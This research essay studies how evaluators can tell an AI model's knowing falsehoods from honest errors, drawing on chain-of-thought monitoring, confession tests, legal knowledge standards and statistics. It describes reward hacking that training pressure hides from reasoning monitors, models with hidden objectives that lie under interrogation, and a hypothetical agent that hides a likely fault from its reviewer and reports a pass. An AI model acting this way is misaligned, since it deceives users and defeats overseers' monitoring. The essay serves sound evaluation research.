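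An evaluator who assumes a model is honest whenever its chain of thought doesn't mention deceiving will label all unwritten deception as honest error. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector tested on those labels might recognize only talk about deceiving. They expect the problem to grow if models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, learn to encode it, or stop reasoning in ordinary language.

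### When training penalizes the reasoning

In 2025, OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* that reading a model's chain of thought could reveal reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers did not intend. GPT-4o, acting as the monitor, detected shortcuts by the stronger o3-mini far better when it read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. Developers could also penalize a model whenever it discusses a shortcut in its reasoning. OpenAI found that light training pressure of this kind could make models both more capable and better aligned.

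A later example of what can go wrong is a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
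| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone monitoring the run by counting hacking-related terms would have seen a large improvement while the hacking itself was probably increasing. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline. The share of hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a drop of a little over a quarter, so the 61% shouldn't be read as the fall in disclosure.

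The run concerned shortcuts, not false statements to raters, but the same pressure could lead a model to hide that it knows an answer is false. If training punishes a model for writing the right answer in its chain of thought before giving a wrong one, the model may stop writing the right answer and still give the wrong one. A written admission would still be strong evidence that the model knew, but the lack of one would be even weaker evidence of an honest error. Evaluators therefore need to know whether the developer ever rewarded or penalized the chain of thought during training.

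Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning text. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models struggled to follow instructions restricting what they wrote in it. But Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than all current models. The test didn't exist when Google released the model, so nobody could have taken this ability into account when first interpreting what the model left out of its reasoning.

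### Confessions to things a model has not done

An evaluator who has no chain of thought to read can ask the model whether it lied. Smith and colleagues expect the question "did you just lie to me" to work extremely well on many models trained to lie, because those models make little effort to hide their lies. But a confession is useful only if honest models rarely confess.

Cooney and colleagues tested this by asking models 40 questions about each of four hidden traits, such as deliberately fabricating citations or promoting themselves over competitors. The models were ordinary releases that nobody had trained to have these traits.

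| Model | False confessions per trait | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% to 20% | 31 of 160 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0% to 2.5% | 1 of 160 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 2.5% | 4 of 160 |

Some of Llama's confessions may be partly true. Ordinary language models do invent citations, so a model that admits to fabricating them is wrong mainly in saying it did so deliberately. This doesn't explain its other answers. In a separate set of 22 yes-or-no questions, Llama affirmed that it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". In a third set, on deliberate underperformance, it falsely confessed on three of 11 questions, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on six. Gemma 3 27B and two OpenAI models made no false confessions.

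Training a real hidden goal into Llama did not make its answers reliable. One version had learned to exploit biases in reward models. It denied this on most of the questions that mentioned reward models, but said yes when asked whether it had a secret objective to take over the world. It also contradicted itself about hidden and secret objectives in the same way as the original model. An evaluator who asked only the general question about having such an objective would have counted its "yes" as a confession, even though the original model gave the same answer.

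Detail doesn't make a confession reliable either. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that, across 14 models with different hidden traits, confession rates varied greatly with both the trait and the question. A control model, trained on the output of a harmless "teacher" model, still confessed to maximizing engagement and collecting data. This confession was specific and sinister-sounding, but it matched none of the hidden traits, and its details depended largely on the question.

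As with an alarm from a probe, a confession is less likely to be true when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden trait and admits it 80% of the time. If models without the trait confess to it 20% of the time, only about 31% of confessions are true. If they confess 2.5% of the time, about 78% are true. The evaluator should therefore measure the rate of false confessions by putting the same questions to a version of the model without the trait, or by asking about traits the model is known not to have. For a single wrong answer, the equivalent control is to ask the model whether it lied in answers it gave sincerely.

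### Training models to confess

Developers can also train models to answer such questions honestly. Li and Phuong (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned a model on conversations in which it sometimes got a factual question wrong and admitted the mistake when asked. Each question also appeared with a correct first answer, so the model couldn't succeed by always confessing. They then gave the model hidden objectives in agentic tasks and interrogated it about them while it was under strong pressure not to reveal them.

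They report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of confessions that are true) and recall *R* (the share of hidden objectives that the model confesses to):

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The trained model scored 0.98, which requires both few false confessions and few missed objectives. The original model scored 0 because it lied under the same interrogation. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objectives, while the original revealed none. Unlike a bare "yes", such details are something an evaluator can check against what the model did.

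The result is encouraging because the training concerned only factual mistakes. But precision, and therefore the F1 score, depends on what share of the tested models have hidden objectives. Suppose a test includes 100 models with hidden objectives and 100 without, and 98 of the first group and two of the second confess to having one. The F1 score is 0.98. If the second group had 10,000 models and confessed at the same 2% rate, there would be 200 false confessions and the score would fall to about 0.49.

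Other researchers ask for the confession in a separately marked part of the output and shield that part from the training pressures that encourage dishonesty. This reduces the incentive to lie in the confession, even if a lie in the main answer would earn approval. However, the confession can still contain honest errors about why the model gave its answer.

The training used by Li and Phuong also leaves it unclear whether a model that admits a wrong answer lied or made an honest error. After such training, the model should admit both equally readily, which is useful in an assistant. But as with any check of its own answer, it may have noticed the mistake only on rereading. The evaluator has to ask whether the model believed the answer was wrong *when it gave it*, and needs evidence that the reply isn't just a new judgement of the answer.

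### Telling a report from a rereading

A language model has no separate memory of having written something. When a user asks a follow-up question, the model works from the conversation and from the activations it computed for each earlier token. Those activations depend on the model and the preceding text, so if researchers feed the same transcript back into the same model, they get essentially the same activations, even if a person wrote the answer. Any trace of what the model believed while answering must therefore be in the text or in those activations.

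Researchers could look for that trace with an invented product. In both versions of the experiment, the assistant earns a commission for selling camera A and has a table listing one waterproof camera and one that isn't. The table correctly lists camera A as not waterproof in the first version, but the two entries are swapped by mistake in the second. The researchers keep only pairs in which the assistant claims "Camera A is waterproof" both times, without writing out any reasoning. The claim is probably a lie in the first version and an honest error in the second.

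The researchers then remove the table but keep the activations the model computed for the claim while the table was still there. They add the manufacturer's data sheet, which shows that camera A isn't waterproof, and ask whether the model believed the claim was false when making it.

| What the table listed for camera A | Answer if the model reports its earlier state | Answer if it only rereads the claim |
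|---|---|---|
| Not waterproof | Yes | Yes |
| Waterproof, by mistake | No | Yes |

The control recomputes the activations for the claim without the table. This makes the two versions identical, so the model should answer both in the same way. If its answers distinguish the lie from the error only when the original activations are kept, its report depends on something that was present when it made the claim. If it says "yes" in both versions even with the original activations, its confession is a judgement about the claim and is not evidence of a lie.

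The experiment requires access to the model's internals. A difference between the reports would show that information about the table survived its removal and influenced them, though the model might be reconstructing what the table listed instead of reporting a belief. Swapping the entries at least ensures that both tables contain the same words. If the reports don't differ, the model may still have known that its claim was false, because removing the table could have removed the only usable record of what it knew.

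## What legal standards of knowledge offer

Courts have long had to separate lies from mistakes on indirect evidence, as anyone sorting a model's approved errors must do. They can't observe what a defendant believed, and they don't have to take the defendant's word for it. Lord Herschell, one of the judges in *Derry v Peek* (1889), wrote that someone's grounds for a statement may be so weak that nobody will accept his claim to have believed it. The legal term for the mental state that makes a person liable is scienter, from the Latin for "knowingly", and different areas of law require different levels of it.

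In *Derry v Peek*, the directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. The company needed government consent, which the directors had assumed it would get but which the government largely refused. An investor sued them for deceit. The Court of Appeal found for him because the directors had no reasonable grounds for their belief. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision. People may deserve blame for forming a belief carelessly, but stating a belief they really hold is not fraud.

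### A ladder of mental states

Actual knowledge is the most demanding standard, but courts do not require certainty to find it. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) explained that without an admission, judges infer knowledge from the circumstances, including what a reasonable person would have known. If they conclude that someone was probably aware of a fact, they may find that the person actually knew it.

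The *Model Penal Code*, a template for US criminal statutes, sets a slightly lower standard. It treats people as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. The Delaware Code contains almost the same words. Missouri based its criminal code on the template but left this rule out. In *State v. Nations*, reproduced by Open Casebook, a Missouri court observed that the state's code, read literally, requires actual knowledge.

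Wilful blindness applies to people who suspect the truth and take steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness requires less. Under *Derry v Peek*, a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without believing it, or without caring whether it is true. US defamation law has a similar rule for statements about public officials. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Supreme Court held that "reckless disregard" requires proof that the speaker actually doubted the statement.

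Negligence depends on what the person should have known. Lord Herschell discusses an earlier case in which a jury cleared a bank's directors of fraud but found them grossly negligent. The judges held that gross negligence could not support a claim for deceit.

Some rules require no mental state. The Supreme Court explains in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) that section 11 of the US Securities Act lets investors sue over an untrue statement of fact in a company's registration statement without proving intent to deceive. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices, also covers claims that would mislead reasonable consumers, even if the company believed those claims.

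Each standard suggests something researchers could look for in a model. In the examples below, a shopping assistant tells a buyer that a camera is waterproof when it is not, and the buyer accepts the claim.

| Standard | Condition to look for in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The right answer is active while the model gives the wrong one | Its reasoning notes that the product table lists the camera as not waterproof |
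| High probability | In that conversation, the model rates its claim as very probably false | Asked for an immediate verdict on the claim, it gives "True" a probability of 0.1 |
| Wilful blindness | The model suspects an error and acts to avoid finding out | It suspects that the listing is wrong and tells its search tool to skip the manufacturer's site |
| Recklessness | The model has no settled belief, can register this, and asserts the claim anyway | The table doesn't mention water, its sampled answers split evenly, and it states the claim flatly |
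| Negligence | A comparable model with the same information would have avoided the error | It misreads a table that similar models read correctly |
| No mental element | The claim is wrong and the buyer accepts it | The table itself was wrong |

The knowledge condition covers the first two rows. The last row corresponds to a plain count of approved errors, which is all we can establish from the approval rates in Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment.

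The high-probability rule requires *awareness* of the probability, so researchers can't apply it to a model just by computing the model's probabilities. A probability they extract may not affect what the model writes. For example, Gekhman and colleagues' probe found right answers that the model never produced.

The exception for people who actually believe otherwise could also apply to a model whose reasoning changes its answer. Suppose a model names option A in 90% of neutral samples, but reasons its way to option B in the disputed conversation. The neutral samples suggest it knew B was probably wrong. But if the reasoning is sincere, the model believed B when it answered, and under the *Model Penal Code* that belief would defeat the finding of knowledge.

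### Suspicion and deliberate avoidance

The leading US definition of wilful blindness, from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), is too narrow to cover every model that could have checked its answer and did not. In that case, SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to look for patents that its fryer might infringe, without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying fryers for sale in the United States.

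The law required proof that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging others to infringe a patent. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness was enough, but only if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The Court rejected a lower court's test of "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" because a known risk is less than a high probability and indifference requires no active effort. It still ruled against Pentalpha. The justices could see no reason for Pentalpha to keep information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

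A chatbot that answers at once, without tools, has almost no opportunity for wilful blindness, since it has no source it could decline to check and nobody it could keep uninformed. The model trained on QuALITY passages cut to a tenth of their length lacked the rest of the text because its developers had removed it, not because the model had avoided it. A developer that suspects its reward favours false answers, and arranges not to find out, would be closer to Pentalpha's position than the model is.

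Agents have more opportunities for willful blindness. Suppose a coding agent suspects that its program fails on empty files. It asks a second model to review the program but leaves empty files out of the description, then tells the user that the program passed review. This closely resembles what Pentalpha did with its lawyer. Merely neglecting to run an available test would be indifference, which isn't enough under *Global-Tech*.

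Repeated trials could show whether neglect is deliberate. Suppose running a test takes an agent one unit of effort, and catching a fault saves it five. An agent trying to produce a working program should run the test whenever it estimates the chance of a fault at above 20%. If it skips tests to save effort, it should skip them mostly on programs it is confident will work. An agent that skips tests to avoid finding faults will instead test a program it considers 10% likely to be faulty and skip the test on one it considers 80% likely to be faulty. Researchers could plant faults of varying obviousness, estimate how strongly the agent suspects each one, and see whether it skips more tests as suspicion rises.

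An innocent agent could produce the same pattern if it had learned that testing for serious faults is wasted effort because it can rarely repair them. To rule this out, researchers could give the agent full credit for passing any fault it finds to someone else. If it still avoids tests that would probably reveal a fault, and does so more when a rater will see the results, deliberate avoidance becomes the better explanation.

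Justice Kennedy, who dissented in *Global-Tech*, argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, since a person can see a high probability that something is true and still conclude that it isn't. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary in this case. Juries can't observe a defendant's mind directly, so they infer knowledge from conduct, and an effort to avoid evidence can support that inference. He added that the law often lets probabilistic judgements count as knowledge.

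His approach suits the knowledge condition better than the majority's. If a model assigns an 80% probability to its program being broken and tells the user that it works, it believes its statement is probably false, so the three-part test covers the case without a separate doctrine. The agent's efforts to avoid running the test are useful evidence that its suspicion was active and affected what it did.

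### Guessing, and being aware of it

Under *Derry v Peek*, asserting something without believing it is fraud, just like asserting something known to be false. Lord Herschell approved an 1850s judgment that explains why. A person who makes a statement for others to act on vouches that they believe it, because listeners will assume they do. A speaker who lacks that belief has therefore misrepresented their own state of mind.

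A model that states a guess as fact may misrepresent its confidence without knowingly giving a false answer. The law can treat guessing and lying alike because either makes the speaker liable, but a developer has reason to distinguish them.

Another judge had written that people who make assertions without knowing whether they are true are as responsible as if they had lied. Lord Herschell argued that this rule must apply only to speakers who are conscious of their ignorance. Taken literally, it would cover everyone who innocently says something false, since they don't know that the statement is false and can't know that it is true, because it isn't.

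Entropy alone can't establish that a model registers its own uncertainty. If a model names Canberra in half of its samples and Sydney in the other half, an observer can see that it is unsure, but no single reply shows that the model registers this. Researchers could test for it by letting the model search before it answers. If it searches mostly on the questions where its samples disagree, information about its uncertainty is available to guide its behaviour. A model that shows this pattern but states a guess without qualification to a rater who can't check it is a fair candidate for recklessness. If it searches no more often when its samples disagree, the unqualified answer looks more like an error about its own reliability.

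*St. Amant* also shows why legal inferences about people don't automatically apply to language models. A political candidate had repeated another man's false statements about a local law officer, and the Supreme Court found no proof that the candidate doubted them. The Court also warned that a claim of good faith would rarely succeed if the speaker had made the story up. Invention is good evidence of bad faith in people, because someone who invents a quotation nearly always knows it. A language model may produce false and genuine quotations by the same process, without checking either against the source, so an invented quotation is weaker evidence of a lie when it comes from a model.

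### The speaker's own belief and the reasonable person

The False Claims Act penalizes those who "knowingly" submit false claims for payment to the US government. According to SCOTUSblog, the statute defines this as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. In 2023, the Supreme Court considered two cases about the supermarket chains SuperValu and Safeway, which might have known their claims were false but could point to a defensible excuse. A lower court had held that defendants cannot act knowingly if their conduct fits an objectively reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule, according to *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the defendants' own beliefs about their claims also count.

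*Derry v Peek* applies the same principle in the opposite direction.

| | The speaker believed the statement | The speaker believed it was false |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable person could have believed it | Honest error | Knowing falsehood, despite the available excuse (*SuperValu*) |
| No reasonable person would have believed it | Honest error, however careless (*Derry v Peek*) | Knowing falsehood |

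Approved errors often fall in the top row, because the raters who accepted them were usually reasonable. Suppose a question about an article has two defensible readings. A model concludes in its reasoning that the intended reading makes option A right, then argues for option B because B is easier to defend. The ambiguity might excuse a student who chose B, but not this model, because it had already concluded that A was the intended answer.

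What a reasonable person would have believed is still evidence of what the speaker believed. Lord Herschell reviewed a case about bank directors in which another judge had asked how anyone could test good faith except by looking at the grounds for a belief. Herschell agreed that weak grounds can show that a speaker never held a professed belief, but he objected that the judge had confused evidence of fraud with fraud itself.

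Tests of language models sometimes measure constructive knowledge, which the Singapore Court of Appeal describes as knowledge that a court attributes to someone because a reasonable person in their position would have had it. The first of Hollinsworth and colleagues' three routes does this by counting a model as believing a statement if the context contains clear evidence for it. A judge model does it too when it labels a reply a lie because the judge knows the right answer, as in EleutherAI's competition. Both methods are useful for finding suspicious answers, but neither shows whether the suspect model held the belief attributed to it.

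The reasonable person is also a poor standard for a model. Jurors can ask what they would have noticed in the defendant's place because they share most of the defendant's abilities. But a language model may solve a hard equation and then misread a table that a child could follow. It is better to compare the model with itself under neutral conditions.

### Opinions that imply more than they state

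Models often avoid flat assertions by writing "I think" or "I believe". In *Omnicare*, a pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Investors argued that saying you believe something amounts to asserting it, so a mistaken opinion is an untrue statement of fact.

The Supreme Court disagreed, using the example of a chief executive who claims that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor has just released a better one, the claim is untrue even if she hasn't heard about it. If she instead says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, her statement is true as long as she does believe it. But if she says this knowing that they rank second, she has misstated a fact about what she believes.

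By this standard, a model's statement "I think the answer is C" is a knowing falsehood only if the model doesn't think the answer is C. Evaluators can therefore still test such a statement with the same indicators of knowledge, but they should compare the results with the model's stated opinion instead of the answer key.

An opinion can also contain factual claims. The Court's executive might say that she believes her televisions are the sharpest because they use patented technology that competitors lack. The reason she gives is a separate factual claim, and it can be false even if her opinion is sincere. Likewise, when a model writes "I think C is right because the article reports rising profits", evaluators should check separately whether the article reports rising profits.

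The boundary between fact and opinion isn't always clear. In a case from 1801 that Lord Herschell describes, a man assured a merchant "of my own knowledge" that a lady was good for credit. One judge thought this was fraud because the man claimed knowledge he didn't have. The others took the phrase as a strong expression of a sincere opinion. A model's "I am certain" raises the same difficulty, but "I checked the article" doesn't, because it describes an action that the model either took or didn't take.

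Finally, an opinion may imply that the speaker has a proper basis for it. Under section 11, the test is what a reasonable investor would understand, so a company may be liable for omitting facts about how little it had looked into the matter. But it doesn't have to disclose every doubt. In an example from the court opinion that BrokeAndBroker reproduces, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it, and it isn't misleading to leave out the doubt.

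A model that has seen a tenth of an article gives readers a false impression if it offers a confident opinion of the whole article. Under section 11's test, that opinion could be misleading whatever the model knew, so its being misleading isn't evidence of a knowing falsehood. A model that considers one weak objection in its reasoning and leaves it out of the answer hasn't necessarily misled anyone.

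### Whose knowledge counts

Companies know things only through people, so courts have had to decide how to combine what those people know. In 1987, a US appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so the bank could know of the withdrawals through one employee and the reporting rule through another.

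Systems made of several AI agents raise the same question. One agent may read a log showing that a test failed, while another, which never sees the log, tells the user that every test passed. The system had the information, and its developer should fix how the agents share it. But the agent that wrote the report made an honest error unless someone can show that it had reason to doubt the result. Combining what each member knows makes sense for assigning responsibility to an organization, but not for deciding whether a particular statement was a lie.

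The same caution applies within one model. If a probe can find the right answer but the model did not use it in producing the reply, that answer is like a fact known only to an employee other than the one who made the statement.

*Quoine v B2C2* concerned knowledge attributed to a program. B2C2, a trading firm, used its own software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. It had written the software to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price, if the exchange ran short of other orders. In April 2017, a failure in Quoine's systems triggered automatic purchases at that price for some of its customers. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 had known of the mistake.

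No person at either firm knew of the trades until afterwards. The court reasoned that the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input and doing only what their programmers had set them to do. It therefore looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer from when he wrote the program until the trades. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The court found that he had neither actual nor constructive knowledge of the mistake.

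Two commentators had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The court replied that the programmer only has to foresee the type of mistake, not the details. It also held that someone who discovers the problem later and leaves the program running to exploit it has the relevant knowledge.

This is a sensible way to judge developers, but it doesn't reveal what a language model believes. B2C2's programmer chose the price and could explain why. Nobody at an AI company chooses a chatbot's individual answers, so a false answer usually can't be traced to a person who decided on it. The court's question about types of mistake is easier to apply to AI. One can ask whether the developer knew that its reward favored persuasive falsehoods, and whether it kept using that reward after finding out.

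The developer and the model can know different things. A developer might knowingly use a reward that produces confident guesses, and is then at fault even though the model has no belief that contradicts those guesses. Or a developer might sincerely think its training will make a model honest, but the trained model contradicts facts in its prompt.

A Georgia court drew a similar distinction in 2025, when it ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. Walters had sued because ChatGPT generated a false claim, in response to a journalist in 2023, that he had been accused of embezzlement. Among other reasons for its ruling, the court held that knowing a model can make mistakes is not the same as knowing that a particular statement is false or seriously doubting it. The ruling concerned the company's state of mind, whereas the knowledge condition depends on whether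 ChatGPT itself had any information that contradicted its claim about Walters.

### Judging one act or estimating a rate

Courts assign blame to a person or company that still exists after the act and can pay damages or go to prison. This explains why they sometimes treat different mental states alike. According to *Global-Tech*, wilful blindness is traditionally treated as knowledge on the ground that wilfully blind defendants are as culpable as those with actual knowledge. Justice Kennedy replied that this claim is debatable even in criminal law, and that retribution has no place in patent law, which exists to promote progress. His reply applies even more strongly to model evaluation, because developers can replace or retrain a model without deciding how much blame it deserves, and grouping lies, avoidance and guesses together would hide which fault they have to fix.

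A court must also reach a verdict in each case. Suppose an evaluator has 100 approved errors and good reason to think that each is 60% likely to be a knowing falsehood. A civil court that asked whether each was more likely than not to be a lie would find that all 100 were lies, but the best estimate is 60. An evaluator who wants a rate should therefore add up the probabilities instead of the verdicts.

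Researchers can also collect evidence about a model that courts cannot collect about a person. A witness who repeats a story remembers telling it before, and nobody can return a defendant to the moment before a disputed statement. Researchers can do almost exactly that with a model by keeping the context fixed up to the first word of the answer, and they can rerun it thousands of times. They can also remove the commission, change the audience or offer a chance to check, one change at a time.

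But rerunning a model doesn't solve the problem courts face. A model that gives the same false answer in all 1,000 runs may believe it or may be lying every time. Rerunning it helps when researchers vary something that would affect a liar and an honest speaker differently, such as whether a checkable record will later expose the claim.

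## How the measured deception rate depends on the test

A measured deception rate depends on how often a model must answer correctly before the evaluator counts it as knowing the answer, and on which outputs the evaluator includes in the denominator. In the invented example below, one model's rate is anywhere from 0.9% to 30%, depending on those two choices.

### One model, nine rates

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and raters approve 1,000 of its wrong answers. An evaluator then asks the model every question again many times, using a neutral prompt, and records how often it answers correctly. The knowledge threshold is the success rate at which the evaluator counts the model as having known the answer. The model reaches a 50% threshold on 300 of the 1,000 questions with approved errors, an 80% threshold on 180, and a 100% threshold on 90. Across all 10,000 questions, it reaches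 the same thresholds on 7,500, 6,000 and 4,500.

| Knowledge threshold | Approved errors counted as known | Share of approved errors | Share of all outputs | Share of questions the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 30% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 180 | 18% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 90 | 9% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

All nine rates describe the same model giving the same answers. A developer can use the share of approved errors to choose a remedy, because it estimates how many of those errors extra information would not fix. The share of all outputs measures how often users will meet a knowing falsehood that a rater missed. The last column measures how often the model misleads when it could have given the right answer.

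Every threshold misclassifies some cases. A model that guesses at random between two options gets at least five out of ten right 62% of the time, so a 50% threshold counts many guesses as knowledge. At 80%, the same model passes about 5% of the time. A 100% threshold can miss real knowledge, since a model that answers correctly 95% of the time gets ten out of ten only 60% of the time, and 50 out of 50 only 8% of the time. This threshold becomes stricter as the evaluator takes more samples, so the result is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the number of samples.

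The evaluator could avoid this by using two thresholds. Errors at or above 80% (180) would count as known, those below 50% (700) would count as not known, and the 120 in between would be left unclassified. The rate is then between 18% and 30%.

The choice of threshold can also change which of two models looks more honest. Suppose a second model has 1,000 approved errors too, of which 250 reach the 50% threshold, 200 reach 80% and 150 reach 100%. It looks more honest than the first model at 50% but less honest at 80% and 100%.

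Changing the denominator can reorder a whole ranking of models. In the next table, A is the original model, and B and C are two more invented ones. Each model gives 10,000 outputs, and the threshold is 80%.

| Model | Approved errors | Counted as known | Questions known | Share of approved errors | Share of all outputs | Share of known questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 180 | 6,000 | 18% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
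| B | 400 | 120 | 9,000 | 30% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| C | 500 | 100 | 2,500 | 20% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Each model scores best on one measure and worst on another. Model B knows most of the answers and makes few honest errors, so a large share of its wrong answers are ones it knows to be false. Model C knows few of the answers and usually says when it doesn't know, so it has few chances to mislead.

The share of approved errors that are knowing falsehoods can rise even when a model improves. Model A's 180 knowing falsehoods make up 18% of its 1,000 approved errors. If it learned the answers to 400 of the questions it had got wrong through honest error, and answered them correctly, the same 180 falsehoods would make up 30% of the remaining 600 errors.

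Published results also depend on the test. On business questions, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 adopted the suggested answer 20.4% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 14.5%. On questions that each model had answered consistently, the rates were 13.9% and 14.1%, so the gap of about six points disappeared. The remaining difference of 0.2 points is not meaningful, because they tested GPT-5.4 on only 300 questions.

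Ren and colleagues calculate the lie rate as a share of all examples in MASK, including those where the model was evasive or had no stable belief. If they counted only replies that were plainly honest or plainly lies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate would rise from 26.6% to about 36%, and GPT-4o's from 44.5% to about two thirds.

### The questions a model knows are not a random sample

Many tests keep only the questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. This removes most honest errors, but the remaining questions are mostly about common, easily checked facts, on which raters are hard to fool. A low deception rate on these questions is weak evidence about the difficult questions where raters approve most errors.

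The filter also means that each model is tested on different questions. Suppose two models both mislead the user on 2% of the easy questions they know the answers to and 10% of the hard ones. The weaker model knows the answers to 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, so it misleads on 28 out of 1,000, or 2.8%. The stronger model knows 900 of each, so it misleads on 108 out of 1,800, or 6%. The stronger model appears about twice as deceptive only because it can answer more of the hard questions. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing models on questions that both can answer, or by reporting a separate rate for each level of difficulty.

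Selecting prompts by how a model responded to them causes a similar problem. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a report published with a new model) describes 500 prompts that ask for a tool the model does not have, such as one for running code. A model fails if it pretends to have used the tool. Anthropic built the set from prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 had failed, and warns that this makes Opus 4.6 look worse than other models. Suppose two models each fail on 20% of prompts, independently of each other. If an evaluator keeps only the prompts the first model failed, that model may fail on nearly all of them when retested, while the second will still fail on about 20%.

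### When two indicators disagree

Suppose the evaluator applies two indicators of knowledge to the same 1,000 approved errors, perhaps neutral questions and a probe. One flags 30% of the errors as known and the other flags 20%. They may agree on anything from none of the errors to 20% of them, and the share flagged by at least one is between 30% and 50%. For two indicators that flag shares *a* and *b*, the limits are

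max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ both ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

max(*a*, *b*) ≤ either ≤ min(1, *a* + *b*).

The two published rates alone aren't enough to narrow these ranges, but an evaluator who ran both tests can count the overlap. Suppose the counts are as follows.

| | Second indicator flags it | Second indicator does not |
|---|---|---|
| First indicator flags it | 120 | 180 |
| First indicator does not | 80 | 620 |

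The measured deception rate is 12% if the evaluator requires both indicators to flag an answer and 38% if one is enough. To choose between these rules, the evaluator needs to know what kinds of mistake the indicators make. An indicator's *sensitivity* is the share of knowing falsehoods that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of honest errors that it clears.

Requiring both indicators makes sense if false alarms are the main problem and the two indicators raise them in different cases, but it assumes that a real belief will usually show up in both. Accepting either indicator makes sense if false alarms are rare and each one finds knowledge that the other misses. Suppose the true deception rate is 15%, each indicator has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent. The measured rate would be about 10% under the "both" rule and about 31% under the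 "either" rule.

Different indicators' mistakes are often correlated. For example, a wrong answer key can cause errors in both a neutral-question test and a probe trained on the same key. The two indicators then agree more often without being more reliable.

A third option is to treat the model's knowledge as an unseen state and estimate it from the pattern of flags. Let *π* be the true rate, *s*₁ and *s*₂ the two sensitivities, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the two specificities. If the indicators make independent mistakes within each group, the share of errors that both flag is

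*π* *s*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *π*)(1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂),

and the other three cells of the table have similar formulas. Statisticians call this a latent class model. With two indicators it has five unknowns, but the table provides only three independent numbers, because its four shares must add up to 100%.

Very different true rates can therefore fit the counts above perfectly, and we cannot tell from the counts alone which is correct. If neither indicator ever raises a false alarm, the true rate is 50%, and the sensitivities are 60% and 40%. If neither ever misses a knowing falsehood, the true rate is about 10%.

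A third indicator would give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough to solve for them but not to check that the indicators' mistakes are independent. A fourth would leave some data for that check. Applying two indicators to two sets of errors with different true deception rates, such as errors from before and after RLHF, would also give enough numbers, but only if the indicators are equally accurate on both sets. RLHF may well change their accuracy.

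Even a statistical model that fits well only sorts the errors into two groups that behave differently on the tests. The groups could be knowing falsehoods and honest errors, but they could also be errors on easy questions and errors on hard ones.

### Correcting for an imperfect indicator

If the evaluator knows an indicator's sensitivity and specificity, a simple formula corrects the rate. The observed rate combines the lies that the indicator catches with the honest errors that it flags by mistake:

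observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose an indicator flags 200 of 1,000 approved errors and has a sensitivity of 80%.

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 24% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 85% | 8% |
| 80% | 0% |

At a specificity of 90%, about 143 of the errors are knowing falsehoods. The indicator catches 114 of them and wrongly flags 86 of the 857 honest errors, for a total of 200. At a specificity of 80%, it would flag 200 errors even if all 1,000 were honest. Below that, the formula gives a negative rate, so at least one of the inputs is wrong.

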